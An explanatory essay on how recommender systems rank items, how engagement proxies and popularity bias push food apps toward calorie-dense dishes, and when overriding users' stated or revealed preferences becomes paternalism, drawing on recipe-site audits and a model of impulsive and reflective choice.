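# Recommender systems that steer users toward harm, and when to override what users want

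## How a recommender works and what counts as a preference

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item in a catalogue and shows the items with the highest predictions. Recommender systems pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube and the restaurants at the top of a food-delivery app. Their catalogues are far too long for anyone to read through, so some selection is necessary. Selecting by predicted response tends to give people things they click, watch or order.

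A recommender can also leave its users worse off. A dinner app that learns from past orders may fill its first screen with calorie-dense food because people order a lot of it. Audits of recipe sites check for this kind of bias. To correct it, the app's designers must rank some dishes above others that users click more, rate higher or ask for by name, which risks overriding the people they meant to help. How serious that is depends on what those people wanted, which is harder to determine than it sounds.

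For example, a woman who orders dinner through such an app picks a burger on six evenings out of ten and a lentil salad on the other four. She gives the burger five stars and the salad four. She has also told the app that she wants to lose weight.

### From a log of orders to a few visible slots

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common design pieced together from company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. The system starts with every item the platform could show. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation, a quick and rough filter, then narrows the rest to about 500 items that this user might plausibly want. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate and sorts the list. Re-ranking then moves some items to improve the list as a whole, for instance by keeping one author from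 filling it. According to Google's course for developers, YouTube's first filter reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and a typical system ends by displaying about ten items.

Recommenders predict a user's response largely from other people's behaviour. The classic technique, collaborative filtering, uses the responses of users with similar records. Amazon's early version amounted to "customers who bought this also bought that". Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains the version that came out of a contest Netflix opened in 2006 with 100 million film ratings from half a million users. The ratings form a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and most cells empty. The method looks for numbers describing each film's hidden attributes and each user's taste for those attributes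 that together reproduce the filled cells, then uses the same numbers to fill the empty ones. One attribute may correspond to comedy, though nobody labelled it. In a dinner app, an attribute might correspond to "fried and filling", and the woman's six burgers would place her near other burger eaters, whose orders would then help decide which new dishes she sees.

The score is usually a weighted sum. For a social media post, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it or share it. Such recorded behaviour, along with orders and viewing time, goes by the name of engagement. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

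Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(share) is the predicted probability that the user shares the post if it appears on her screen, and the other terms work the same way. Machine learning models estimate these probabilities. People at the company determine the weights, either by setting them directly or by choosing a larger target, such as how many users return, and letting an algorithm tune the weights toward it. xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation for the main feed of X (formerly Twitter), describes the same structure, in which a large neural network predicts each kind of engagement and a weighted combination of those predictions gives the final score.

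Food apps predict different actions but do similar arithmetic. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025), on sponsored listings at the delivery company DoorDash, works with the chances that a customer will click, add something to the basket and place an order. An app that scored dishes only by the chance of an order would give the woman's burger 0.6 and her salad 0.4. Sorting uses only which score is higher, so the burger would go on top on all ten evenings, including the four when she would have picked the salad. Adding her star ratings to the formula would not change the order, since they favour the burger too. Her wish to lose weight could change it only if somebody had added a term for that wish to the formula.

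### Objectives, proxies and steering without intent

A recommender's objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximize. A company may care most about a broad goal, such as having satisfied customers who keep coming back. But Narayanan points out that nobody has a good way to measure how one post affects that goal, whereas the system immediately records whether a user engaged with each post it shows. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that matters but is hard to measure.

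How a proxy fails depends on what it leaves out. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company switched to expected viewing time. Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, describes a more serious case in which an American health system's algorithm used spending as a proxy for health. The health system had spent more on white patients than on equally healthy Black patients, so the algorithm prioritised white patients for additional services.

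The gap is easy to see in food delivery. *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (Granado, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) presents a recommender for Latin America's largest delivery app and describes the task as helping users find meals "they truly enjoy". It reports that conversion, the share of views or visits that end in a purchase, rose 97% on the cards that display collections of dishes and 1.4% across the app, compared with a baseline that ranks by popularity. An order is fair evidence that a customer expected to enjoy a meal, weaker evidence that she did, and almost no evidence of whether she was glad of it a month later. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), which describes the ranking system at the delivery platform Wolt, also uses conversion as its core online metric. The system's designers set out to balance showing people new places with serving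 those who want their usual, a trade-off that does not involve nutrition.

Suppose the app has room for only one dish, and the woman orders only when it is the one she is in the mood for. Showing the burger every evening gets an order on 60 evenings in 100. Showing the dishes at random in her own proportions, six burgers to four salads, gets 52, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A system that maximises orders will therefore show her the burger every time, even if nobody at the company wants customers to eat badly.

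Facebook offers a documented example on a larger scale. In 2018 it introduced a ranking formula meant to favour friends and family over media and brands, which gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 times that of a like. Narayanan, who reconstructed the formula partly from leaked documents, suspects that this change also failed to work as intended, because comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract comments, but he acknowledges that this is an inference.

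A company can knowingly allow harm without wanting it. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world", so that it could demote them. The first successful version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often. The company weighed the harm against the lost visits and deployed a weaker version.

### Four things that go by the name of preference

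"Want" can refer to a choice, a rating of one item, a standing goal, or what a person would endorse on reflection, and for the woman with the burger these differ. A natural defence of any such ranking, that it gives people what they want, is therefore ambiguous.

Choices are the easiest evidence of preference to collect, and by far the most plentiful. Economists call the preference that a choice supposedly shows a revealed preference, an idea that rests on a reasonable distrust of what people say they want. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the standard example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal. He considers the idea partly true. One difficulty is that a single act can have many explanations. Brown imagines someone who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds, which would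 produce the same log entry in any of six cases. He may enjoy such videos and want more. This one may merely have caught his eye, and he has no view about either kind. He may think it a waste of time and prefer the one he skipped, or he may wish the app would offer something else entirely. He may have watched it out of loathing, or he may have watched nothing because his spouse was talking to him.

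Repeated choices are somewhat better evidence of a preference. A twelve-second pause can be an accident, but six burgers in ten evenings can hardly all be. The count still doesn't show whether the person enjoys burgers, eats them out of habit, or gives in after a long day.

A rating at least involves a judgement, but *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) cautions against treating it as one true degree of liking, because it depends on the wording of the question, the user's mood and how long ago she consumed the item. A user who gives a burger five stars right after eating it is mostly rating how it tasted. If the app had asked her the next morning whether she was glad she ordered it, she might have given it three.

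Her wish to lose weight is a different sort of statement because it concerns a pattern of meals. One burger doesn't contradict it, but six in a fortnight might. Researchers call both ratings and goals stated preferences, meaning whatever a user tells the system. The shared label hides a conflict, because she rates the burger higher but the salad better suits her goal. Builders of recommenders have largely stopped using ratings. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that systems using ratings lost favour because they predict behaviour less well. That is a decisive objection only if a recommender's sole purpose is to predict behaviour.

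A considered preference is what a user would endorse on reflection, even if she has never stated it or acted on it. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) describes it as the choice people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Many users who deplore the heated tone of online debate still engage with outrage, and on this account their clicks are poor evidence of what they would choose under those conditions. Something similar may be true of the Netflix users in Morewedge's example, who save *Planet Earth* to a watch list and then binge on *Bridgerton*.

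A person's stated goal can differ from her considered preference. The woman may have entered "lose weight" to please her doctor. On thinking it over, she might drop the goal, or keep it and decide that two burgers a week are compatible with it. A stated goal is therefore fallible evidence of a considered preference, though probably better evidence than a late-evening order. Theories differ on what the reflection should consist of and whether any system could discover its result. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare (how well a person's life goes) relate. The field's habit of calling all four things "preferences" supports their claim.

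### Worse by whose measure

An outcome is harmful if it leaves someone worse off than she would otherwise have been. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) turns this comparison into a test. Before making a suggestion, a system could check whether following it would leave the user better off than her next-best alternative. The burger at the top of the screen may well fail this test if the woman would otherwise have had the salad, but it may pass if she would otherwise have skipped dinner and finished a packet of biscuits.

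The comparison also needs a measure, which could be the user's own considered standard or an outside measure such as a health score. A health score is a numerical rating of a dish's nutritional quality, which researchers usually base on limits from the UK Food Standards Agency or the World Health Organization.

A health score and the standard a user holds after reflection can differ on whether a recommendation makes the user worse off. A retired cook of eighty, for example, may know his cholesterol figures, have discussed them with his doctor, and have decided that he would rather keep eating burgers than gain whatever time he might by giving them up. An app that shows him burgers makes him worse off by the health score but no worse off by his own standard. The reverse happens when an app that ranks for health tempts a committed vegetarian, one tired evening, into eating grilled chicken instead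 of her usual cheese pie. Her nutrition improves, but by her own standard she has done something wrong.

The woman who wants to lose weight is an easy case because both measures probably favour the salad. Even for her they can disagree, since a salty salad can score badly on nutrition and still help her lose weight. The health score is much easier to apply, because designers can compute it from a recipe and rank by it at once, whereas a considered standard requires knowledge of the particular person. If designers use a health score instead of that knowledge, they are relying on another proxy for what the person wants.

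### Two forms of the dilemma

Suppose now that the designers move the salad to the top of the woman's screen. In this first form of the dilemma, her behaviour conflicts with a goal she has stated, and the change follows her stated goal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) would support this change. It holds that claims about what benefits users over the long run need evidence of desires users have explicitly expressed, and that ambiguous behaviour is not enough.

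The designers are still choosing among things she has told them, since she also gave the five stars. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak preference about one's own preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. A box she ticked in January is a weak reason to change her dinners if she has enjoyed her burgers ever since. It would be a much stronger reason if she renewed the goal every week and complained about the app's suggestions.

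In the second form, the same woman has set no weight goal and has told the app that she loves burgers, knows what is in them and wants them at the top. Her orders, ratings and explicit request now all agree, so the principle of going by what users expressly say, which supported the earlier correction, now counts against it. A designer who demotes the burger anyway can rely only on a health score or a guess about what she would think on further reflection. Overriding her request on either basis, for her own good and without her consent, is paternalism.

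## Why recipe recommenders favour calorie-dense food

A dinner app might fill its first screen with burgers because most of its dishes are unhealthy, because its customers prefer fattier food, or because its ranking method exaggerates that preference and shows burgers every evening to people who only sometimes want them. Only the exaggeration is the recommender's own doing, so it matters how much each cause contributes. There is a fairly good answer for recipes, because researchers have copied the public user ratings from Allrecipes.com, a large American recipe site, and run standard recommenders on them. Delivery companies keep their order logs private, so the evidence about their apps is thinner.

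### How healthy the recipes are

In *Investigating the Healthiness of Internet-Sourced Recipes*, Trattner and Elsweiler (2017) collected 60,983 recipes published on Allrecipes between 2000 and 2015. Allrecipes had estimated nutrition figures for 58,263 of them by matching the ingredients against a food database. The data also included about a million ratings and comments and 17 million bookmarks.

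They scored each recipe against two official standards. One comes from the "traffic light" labels that the UK Food Standards Agency (FSA) designed for food packaging, which show green, amber or red for each of fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt. The FSA score counts green as 1, amber as 2 and red as 3, then adds up the four, so it ranges from 4 (healthiest) to 12 (least healthy). For example, *Boosting Health?* (Starke, El Majjodi and Trattner, 2022) shows a fish taco recipe labelled amber for fat and saturated fat and green for sugar and salt, which gives a score of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6.

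The other standard uses ranges that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends for a day's diet. Trattner and Elsweiler took seven of these, for protein, carbohydrates, sugar, sodium, fat, saturated fat and fibre, and gave a recipe one point for each range it met. Here a high score is good.

The recipes did badly by the WHO standard. Only 79 met all seven ranges, and about two thirds met one or two. The standard is harsh for a single dish, which doesn't have to balance a day's diet, but whole days did no better. Trattner and Elsweiler also combined the site's breakfasts, lunches and dinners in every possible way, and more than three quarters of the combinations with enough calories for a day met at most one range. The recipes did less badly by the FSA standard, with an average score of 8.13, close to the middle of the scale, where a dish with four ambers would score.

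Neither score counts calories, but fat is the most calorie-rich nutrient, so worse scores tend to go with higher calorie density, at least at the extremes. Desserts had the worst average FSA score of any category (9.64) and 331 kilocalories per 100 grams, while the site's "healthy" category had the best score (5.60) and 108 kilocalories. But a salty broth would get a worse FSA score for its salt even though it contains hardly any energy.

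A companion audit, *Estimating the Healthiness of Internet Recipes* (Trattner, Elsweiler and Howard, 2017), compared 5,237 main meals from Allrecipes with celebrity chefs' recipes and supermarket ready meals. Overall, the internet recipes were the least healthy of the three. A recommender that picked main meals from Allrecipes at random would therefore suggest meals that were, on average, less healthy than supermarket ready meals.

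### What users rate highly

Trattner and Elsweiler tested whether users favour less healthy recipes, using the 1,963 recipes with at least 100 ratings and comments. Recipes with higher ratings tended to have worse FSA scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with FSA scores was 0.10 for the warmth of the comments and 0.06 for the number of ratings. Only the warmth of the comments had a statistically significant correlation with the WHO score, and it was tiny.

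Bookmarks are doubtful evidence that people like unhealthy recipes. Trattner and Elsweiler's analysis reports no significant correlations for bookmarks, and in its statistical model of the FSA score, recipes with more bookmarks were healthier than others with similar ratings and comments. Their discussion still lists bookmarks alongside ratings and comments as a sign that people like unhealthy recipes. *Exploiting Food Choice Biases for Healthier Recipe Recommendation* (Elsweiler, Trattner and Harvey, 2017) repeats this claim and links the same signals to more fat, sugar and calories.

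The type of dish predicted a recipe's FSA score far better than users' behaviour did. The model's fit was 0.36 out of 1 when it used only the recipe's category, such as dessert or soup, and 0.04 when it used only ratings, comments and bookmarks. When Elsweiler and colleagues compared pairs of recipes with very similar ingredients, the correlation between ratings and the FSA score shrank to 0.03. The ratings therefore provide little evidence that people seek out the fattier version of a given dish.

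In a controlled study, however, Elsweiler and colleagues showed people pairs of recipes and asked which contained more fat and which they preferred. Participants could not reliably identify the fattier recipe, yet on average they preferred it. People may therefore favour rich food partly without deciding to eat unhealthily. Photographs may be one influence, since they helped predict which recipes participants chose.

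Star ratings are stated preferences, but for food they mostly don't correct for what people click or order on impulse. Of all the signals in the Allrecipes data, the rating had the strongest link with a poor FSA score. *Eating Healthier* (2020) warns that ratings are a bad guide to healthiness because many highly rated recipes are quite unhealthy. The woman with the dinner app fits this pattern, since only her stated goal of losing weight favours the salad.

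### What the algorithms add

Even a weak preference among users could produce strongly skewed recommendations, depending on how the ranking method handles it. Trattner and Elsweiler tested nine methods on the ratings of 4,791 users, each of whom had rated at least 20 of the 1,963 recipes. They hid a fifth of the ratings at a time, trained each method on the rest and had it list five recipes for every user. They counted a method as accurate if it ranked the hidden recipes near the top of its lists.

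| Method | How it picks recipes | Accuracy (maximum 1) | Average FSA score of its picks | Difference from what users had rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Dirichlet allocation | Infers hidden taste profiles | 0.0395 | 9.11 | +0.50 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Infers hidden attributes of recipes and users | 0.0365 | 9.11 | +0.50 |
| Association rules | "People who rated this also rated that" | 0.0343 | 9.21 | +0.60 |
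| Sparse linear method | Learns weighted links between recipes | 0.0326 | 8.91 | +0.30 |
| Bayesian personalised ranking | Learns to place rated recipes above unrated ones | 0.0325 | 9.25 | +0.64 |
| Most popular | Offers everyone the most popular recipes | 0.0294 | 9.00 | +0.39 |
| Similar users | Copies users with similar ratings | 0.0240 | 8.99 | +0.37 |
| Similar recipes | Finds recipes with similar ratings | 0.0178 | 8.65 | +0.04 |
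| Random | Draws recipes at random | 0.0029 | 8.49 | −0.13 |

This experiment is the primary source for the often repeated finding that recommenders suggest less healthy food than people choose for themselves. Every method except the random draw picked recipes with worse FSA scores than the ones users had rated, and the WHO scores showed the same pattern. Elsweiler and colleagues later described the comparison group as recipes that users had rated positively, but the table includes all the recipes a user had rated. The difference is probably small, because the site's average rating is 4.29 stars out of 5.

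A half-point difference means that one nutrient is one colour worse in every second recommended dish, such as amber instead of green for sugar. This is a modest change for a single dinner.

The most accurate method raised the average FSA score by about as much as the site's popularity pattern and the users' own selection had together. The full collection averages 8.13, the 1,963 heavily rated recipes average 8.49, and the recipes that these active users had rated average 8.61 (the table's second-to-last column minus its last). The most accurate method's picks average 9.11.

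More accurate methods tended to recommend less healthy recipes, but there were exceptions. Bayesian personalised ranking had the worst FSA score and only middling accuracy, while the sparse linear method was about as accurate with a much smaller shift towards unhealthy recipes. Some of the exaggeration therefore does not improve accuracy. Trattner and Elsweiler also reduced the exaggeration by re-ranking the lists on health scores, but this made the lists somewhat less accurate.

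Besides being old, the experiment covers only one site with mostly American users, and nobody saw the recommended lists. All nine methods were also poor at predicting which recipes people would rate. *Food Recommender Systems* (Trattner and Elsweiler, 2017), a survey of the field, notes that recommenders typically do worse on recipes than on other items. The direction of the effect is well supported for this dataset, but its size could easily differ on another site or with a current neural network.

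### How a ranking exaggerates a taste

Popularity partly explains why recipe recommenders favour calorie-dense food. On Allrecipes, about 3% of the recipes had at least 100 ratings, and *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) describes the same imbalance in online shopping and social networks. Recommenders often amplify this imbalance by showing popular items more often than their share of the data justifies.

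Recipe recommenders favour calorie-dense food because of how they treat missing ratings. A missing rating usually means only that the user never came across the recipe, but several of the nine methods treat it as weak evidence that the user isn't interested. If few people have seen a lentil soup, these methods rank it lower, so even fewer people see it and its ratings stay missing. Widely seen dishes keep collecting ratings and are recommended more often as a result. Testing on old data adds to the problem because the ratings held back for the test are disproportionately for popular recipes, so methods that recommend those recipes score well.

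This process does not depend on nutrition, so it favours unhealthy food only if the popular dishes happen to be unhealthy. Across all 1,963 recipes, the correlation between a recipe's number of ratings and its FSA score was just 0.06, but a recommender shows only the very top of its ranking. The "most popular" method drew on a handful of recipes, whose FSA scores averaged 9.00. The top recipes on another site could be quite different.

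*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) uses a definition under which a focus on popular items counts as popularity bias only if it limits the system's value or harms somebody. By that definition, recommending a popular vegetable curry to everyone may be fine.

The other part of the explanation would hold even if every dish were equally well known. When the app had room for only one dish, showing the woman her burger every evening beat a proportional mix by 6 orders in ten evenings to 5.2. More generally, suppose a user wants her favourite on a share *p* of evenings and one other dish on the rest. Always showing the favourite succeeds with probability *p*. Showing the two in proportion succeeds with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The difference is

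(1 − *p*) × (2*p* − 1),

which is positive whenever *p* lies between one half and one. For the burger it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 0.8 of an evening in ten. The formula also implies that a very slight preference is enough. Someone who wants burgers on 51% of evenings gets the same screen as someone who wants them on 99%.

A longer list often doesn't solve this, even though one burger and one salad would suit the woman every evening, because the system scores each dish separately. Suppose the app carries many kinds of burger and any of them will do on a burger evening. Each burger then scores 0.6 and each salad 0.4, so the top five dishes are all burgers. Replacing one of them with a salad would raise her chance of finding dinner from 60% to 100%. Yet if designers judge a list by how many dishes match what the user wanted, the five burgers do better, averaging 3.0 matches an evening against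 2.8 for the mixed list. Here the exaggeration also hurts the company, which loses four orders in ten.

Ingredient-based methods can exaggerate in the same way. *Food Recommender Systems* describes an approach that splits recipes into ingredients and raises the score of any recipe containing ingredients the user has liked. If a user has liked three dishes made with cream, every other dish made with cream gets a higher score, including ones she has never seen.

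Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed a remedy in 2018 under the name of calibrated recommendation. If someone has watched 70 romantic films and 30 action films, he argued, about 70% of the recommended films should be romances and about 30% action films. His method measures how far a list departs from the user's past proportions and subtracts a penalty for the departure from the list's total predicted score. For the woman with the dinner app, who orders six burgers to four salads, the departure is

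0.6 × ln(0.6 / *b*) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / *s*),

where *b* and *s* are the shares of burgers and salads in the list. It is zero for six burgers and four salads and about 0.10 for eight and two. It grows without limit as the salads disappear, so Steck adds a small correction to keep it finite. Designers choose how heavily the penalty counts against predicted taste.

Researchers have since begun to measure calibration as well as use it as a method. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a study of music, film and anime recommenders that measured how far lists strayed from the genre proportions in users' histories and how much they amplified popularity. Certain genres contributed strongly to both problems. The gap between 8.61 and 9.11 on Allrecipes is a similar departure, measured by FSA score instead of genre.

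Calibration would only partly help the woman trying to lose weight. It would restore the four salads that an accuracy-maximising system had dropped, but it would also keep the six burgers, because it aims to match her past orders. If earlier recommendations influenced those orders, calibration would preserve that influence too.

### Delivery apps and language models

The Allrecipes data end in 2015, and most people who use their phone to get dinner now use food-ordering apps instead. *Combo Deals, Junk Meals* (Morrison, Dono and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of these apps from Australia, New Zealand, Brazil and Canada, with data from 2019 to 2022. The studies made 29 comparisons of how often healthy and unhealthy items had a given promotion, such as a prominent position, a photograph or a combination deal. Unhealthy items were more likely to have the promotion in 17 comparisons,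 and there was no significant difference in nine. Healthy items were more likely to have it in the other three, where the promotion was a claim that the food was healthy.

A New Zealand study comes close to testing popularity directly. It classified 25,877 menu items and found that 73% were "discretionary", meaning high in energy and poor in nutrients, according to *The Public Health Implications of Online Food Delivery Platforms* (Gupta, Bennett and Peeters, 2026). The odds that the platform listed an item as "most popular" were twice as high for discretionary items as for the others. If 10 in 100 of the healthier dishes had that label, for example, about 18 in 100 of the discretionary ones would. In Sydney, researchers classed over 80% of 13,841 Uber Eats items as discretionary. Those items were also more likely to be labelled "most popular", according to *Digital marketing techniques within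 online food retail platforms*, a scoping review from late 2025.

These figures are consistent with the mechanism from the recipe experiments but don't demonstrate it. When three quarters of a menu is unhealthy, a random selection from it will also be mostly unhealthy. The odds ratio of 2 shows a further tilt toward unhealthy food. But if the "most popular" list reflects past orders, customers' tastes may explain that entire tilt, without the platform exaggerating them.

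*Shaping a healthier digital food environment in Malaysia*, a commentary from 2026, makes the stronger claim that delivery apps systematically push energy-dense food higher because they rank by past orders, ratings and reviews. This is plausible given the evidence above, but the commentary doesn't measure it. Testing it would require comparing what each customer sees with what that customer has ordered, as Trattner and Elsweiler did with ratings. The studies in Morrison and colleagues' review recorded menus, home pages and promotions, and the published evaluations of the recommenders at iFood and Wolt report purchases, so neither tests the claim.

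Users who look for healthier food on these apps may not get much help. *Healthy or misleading?* (2026) classed about 80% of the outlets in an Australian platform's "healthy" category as less healthy, and independent takeaways were the most common type. It classified outlets by type, so a takeaway with a few good salads could count as less healthy. Even so, the category is a poor guide for someone whose stated goal is to eat healthier food.

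People can also ask a language model what to cook. The model doesn't need the ratings table, but it may still have the same biases. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes two ways popularity can affect a model's recommendations. Popularity affects which items a user came across in the past, and so what her history contains. It can also influence the model's reasoning directly, even when nothing in her history supports the popular choice.

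A model given a user's history can also exaggerate her tastes. *Avoiding Over-Personalization with Rule-Guided Knowledge Graph Adaptation for LLM Recommendations* (2025) gives the example of a user whose profile ties Italian food so closely to tomatoes that the bias becomes "tomato-centric". To measure the strength of such a tie, it adds up how far the user's ratings of recipes with both features lie above a neutral rating, then divides by the neutral rating times the total number of her Italian recipes. Suppose she has rated ten Italian recipes, nine of which contain tomato, and gave each of those nine five stars, where three is neutral. The score is (9 × 2) / (3 × 10) = 0.6, which is above the example threshold of 0.5, so the system would adjust her profile before the model makes its suggestion.

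The same tie would make the suggestions fattier if the ingredient were cream instead of tomato, and healthier if it were lentils. This kind of measure detects repetition, but it doesn't show whether a language model's dinner ideas are better or worse for people than a recipe site's. That would require an audit that scores the suggested meals for nutrition and compares them with what the same users already cook.

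### From the screen to the plate

There is good evidence that the way recipes are displayed affects which ones people pick. Starke, Willemsen and Trattner (2021), in *Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through Visual Attractiveness*, asked 239 people to search for recipes and select the ones they liked most. Participants tended to choose healthier recipes when these appeared at the top of the list or had an attractive photograph. Presumably, the same placement and photographs would also make people more likely to choose calorie-dense recipes, such as burgers. The study did not measure whether participants cooked or ate the dishes they chose.

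For delivery apps, most of the evidence on diets is correlational. *Beyond one-shot nudges* (2026) cites research in which frequent users consumed more fast food and sugary drinks and were more likely to have obesity. Gupta and colleagues describe surveys of working professionals in the Indian cities of Kochi and Ahmedabad, in which frequent use was associated with larger portions and perceived changes in body weight. Surveys like these, taken at a single point in time, can't show whether the apps changed anyone's diet or whether people who already liked fast food used them more. British interviews that Gupta and colleagues cite give some reason to suspect the latter, because users expected the food on delivery apps to be unhealthy and did not go there for healthy meals.

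In the summary of their review, Gupta and colleagues write that algorithmic personalisation reinforces unhealthy eating by making less healthy options more visible. The audits support the claim about visibility, at least for promotions. No comparable evidence shows that a poor recommendation changes a person's diet over weeks or months. An experiment could test this by varying the ranking for real customers and recording everything they eat, including meals from elsewhere, since someone who doesn't see a burger on the app may still buy one on the way home.

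## How engagement can rise while users become worse off

Suppose the dinner app adds a feed of short cooking videos, and the woman who wants to lose weight opens it after work. With version A of the feed, she watches 2 videos, each worth 1 unit more to her than what she would otherwise have done with the time. With version B, she watches 10 videos, each worth 0.2 units less than the alternative. Switching from A to B raises engagement fivefold and lowers her welfare from 2 to −2. A company that tracks viewing time would record the switch as a success.

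Some of B's videos can be better than her alternative. If the first two are worth 3 units more than the alternative and the other eight are worth 1 unit less, the average is still −0.2. This doesn't explain why she would watch those eight, or why she would open the feed again the next evening.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she knows it. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will move it out of reach. She would probably have welcomed a refill of salad. The host means well in both cases, and the platform in the paper's model is likewise designed only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it infers what users want from what they do, so the harm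 doesn't depend on a profit motive.

The model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which makes their measure of welfare a kind of considered preference. Four quantities describe the feed and the user:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as she still wants more.
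- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead of watching one more item.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants to continue.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of them costs her *W*, because she gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the phases together gives

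Engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Feed A fits the model with *v* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 1/2 and *p* = 0. The table shows what happens if the platform makes the videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos per visit | Of these, unwanted | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
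| 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | none, since she stays away | – | 0 |

At a moreishness of 0.7, each visit would leave her a third of a unit worse off. Her reflective self decides whether to open the feed and foresees that she would watch too much, so she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. The company sees her sessions lengthen steadily from 2 videos to 4, and then she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who publicly announce that they are deleting an account, who are often the platform's heaviest users.

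An average session of 4 videos can also leave the woman better off. If the span rose from 1/2 to 3/4 and the videos stayed free of moreishness, she would again watch 4 on average, but she would gain 4 units from them instead of 0. The company would see the same average session length in both cases.

Greater moreishness can even help her if it comes with more value. Suppose more moreish videos also tend to be more useful, so that the value of an item rises by 2*p*. As moreishness rises from 0 to 1/2, she goes from watching 2 videos a visit to 3, and her welfare also climbs from 2 to 3. Her welfare declines beyond that point and reaches zero at a moreishness of about 0.84, when she watches more than seven videos a visit.

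In an extension of the model, users choose from several options on the screen instead of watching a single stream. If each option has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five options and 65% with ten. But more options also improve the best choice available to the reflective self, so the ideal number balances this benefit against the added temptation. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, maximising engagement tends to put more options on the screen than is best for the user, although they also construct an exception.

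The model assumes that users estimate correctly what a visit will be worth to them. Under that assumption feed B would have no users, because anyone who expected to lose 2 units would never open it. Moreishness can cancel all of a feed's value to such users, but it can't leave them worse off than if the feed did not exist. Lasting losses require something more, such as users misjudging their own behaviour or losing something by staying away. The model also assumes that tastes are fixed, although recommendations may change them.

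### Losses without temptation

According to a theorem in the same paper, if the most engaging content is worse for the user than some other available content, then it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case doesn't involve the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough. Suppose the woman wants to learn to poach an egg, and wants to watch each video in a series because she still can't do it. With a span of 0.8 and a value of 1.2 per video, she watches 5 videos and gains 1 unit in total, whereas feed A gave her 2 units in 2 videos.

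*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) cites a real experiment with a similar result. The experiment compared people's clicks with their ratings and found that some clicks came from users who had trouble finding the information they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have encouraged more of this.

Engagement can also mislead because it usually records whether people watched something, not how much they valued it. Suppose everyone watches videos of quick pasta dishes and gets 1 unit of value from each. Videos about fermentation are worth 5 units each to one user in ten, and the other nine skip them. If the app has 20 slots to fill for each user and shows only pasta, each user watches 20 videos and gets 20 units. The app could instead show everyone a fermentation video first, then fill the remaining slots with fermentation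 for those who watched it and pasta for everyone else. Average views per user would fall to 19.1, but average value would rise to 27.1 units.

A company that judged the trial by views would cancel it because engagement fell by 4.5%, even though welfare rose by more than a third. The company could not have found the problem in data from the pasta-only feed, because the fermentation enthusiasts watch the pasta videos too. Some users are worse off than they would be with a slightly riskier feed, even though nobody in this example lacks self-control or regrets an evening spent watching.

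### Knowing a user's weaknesses

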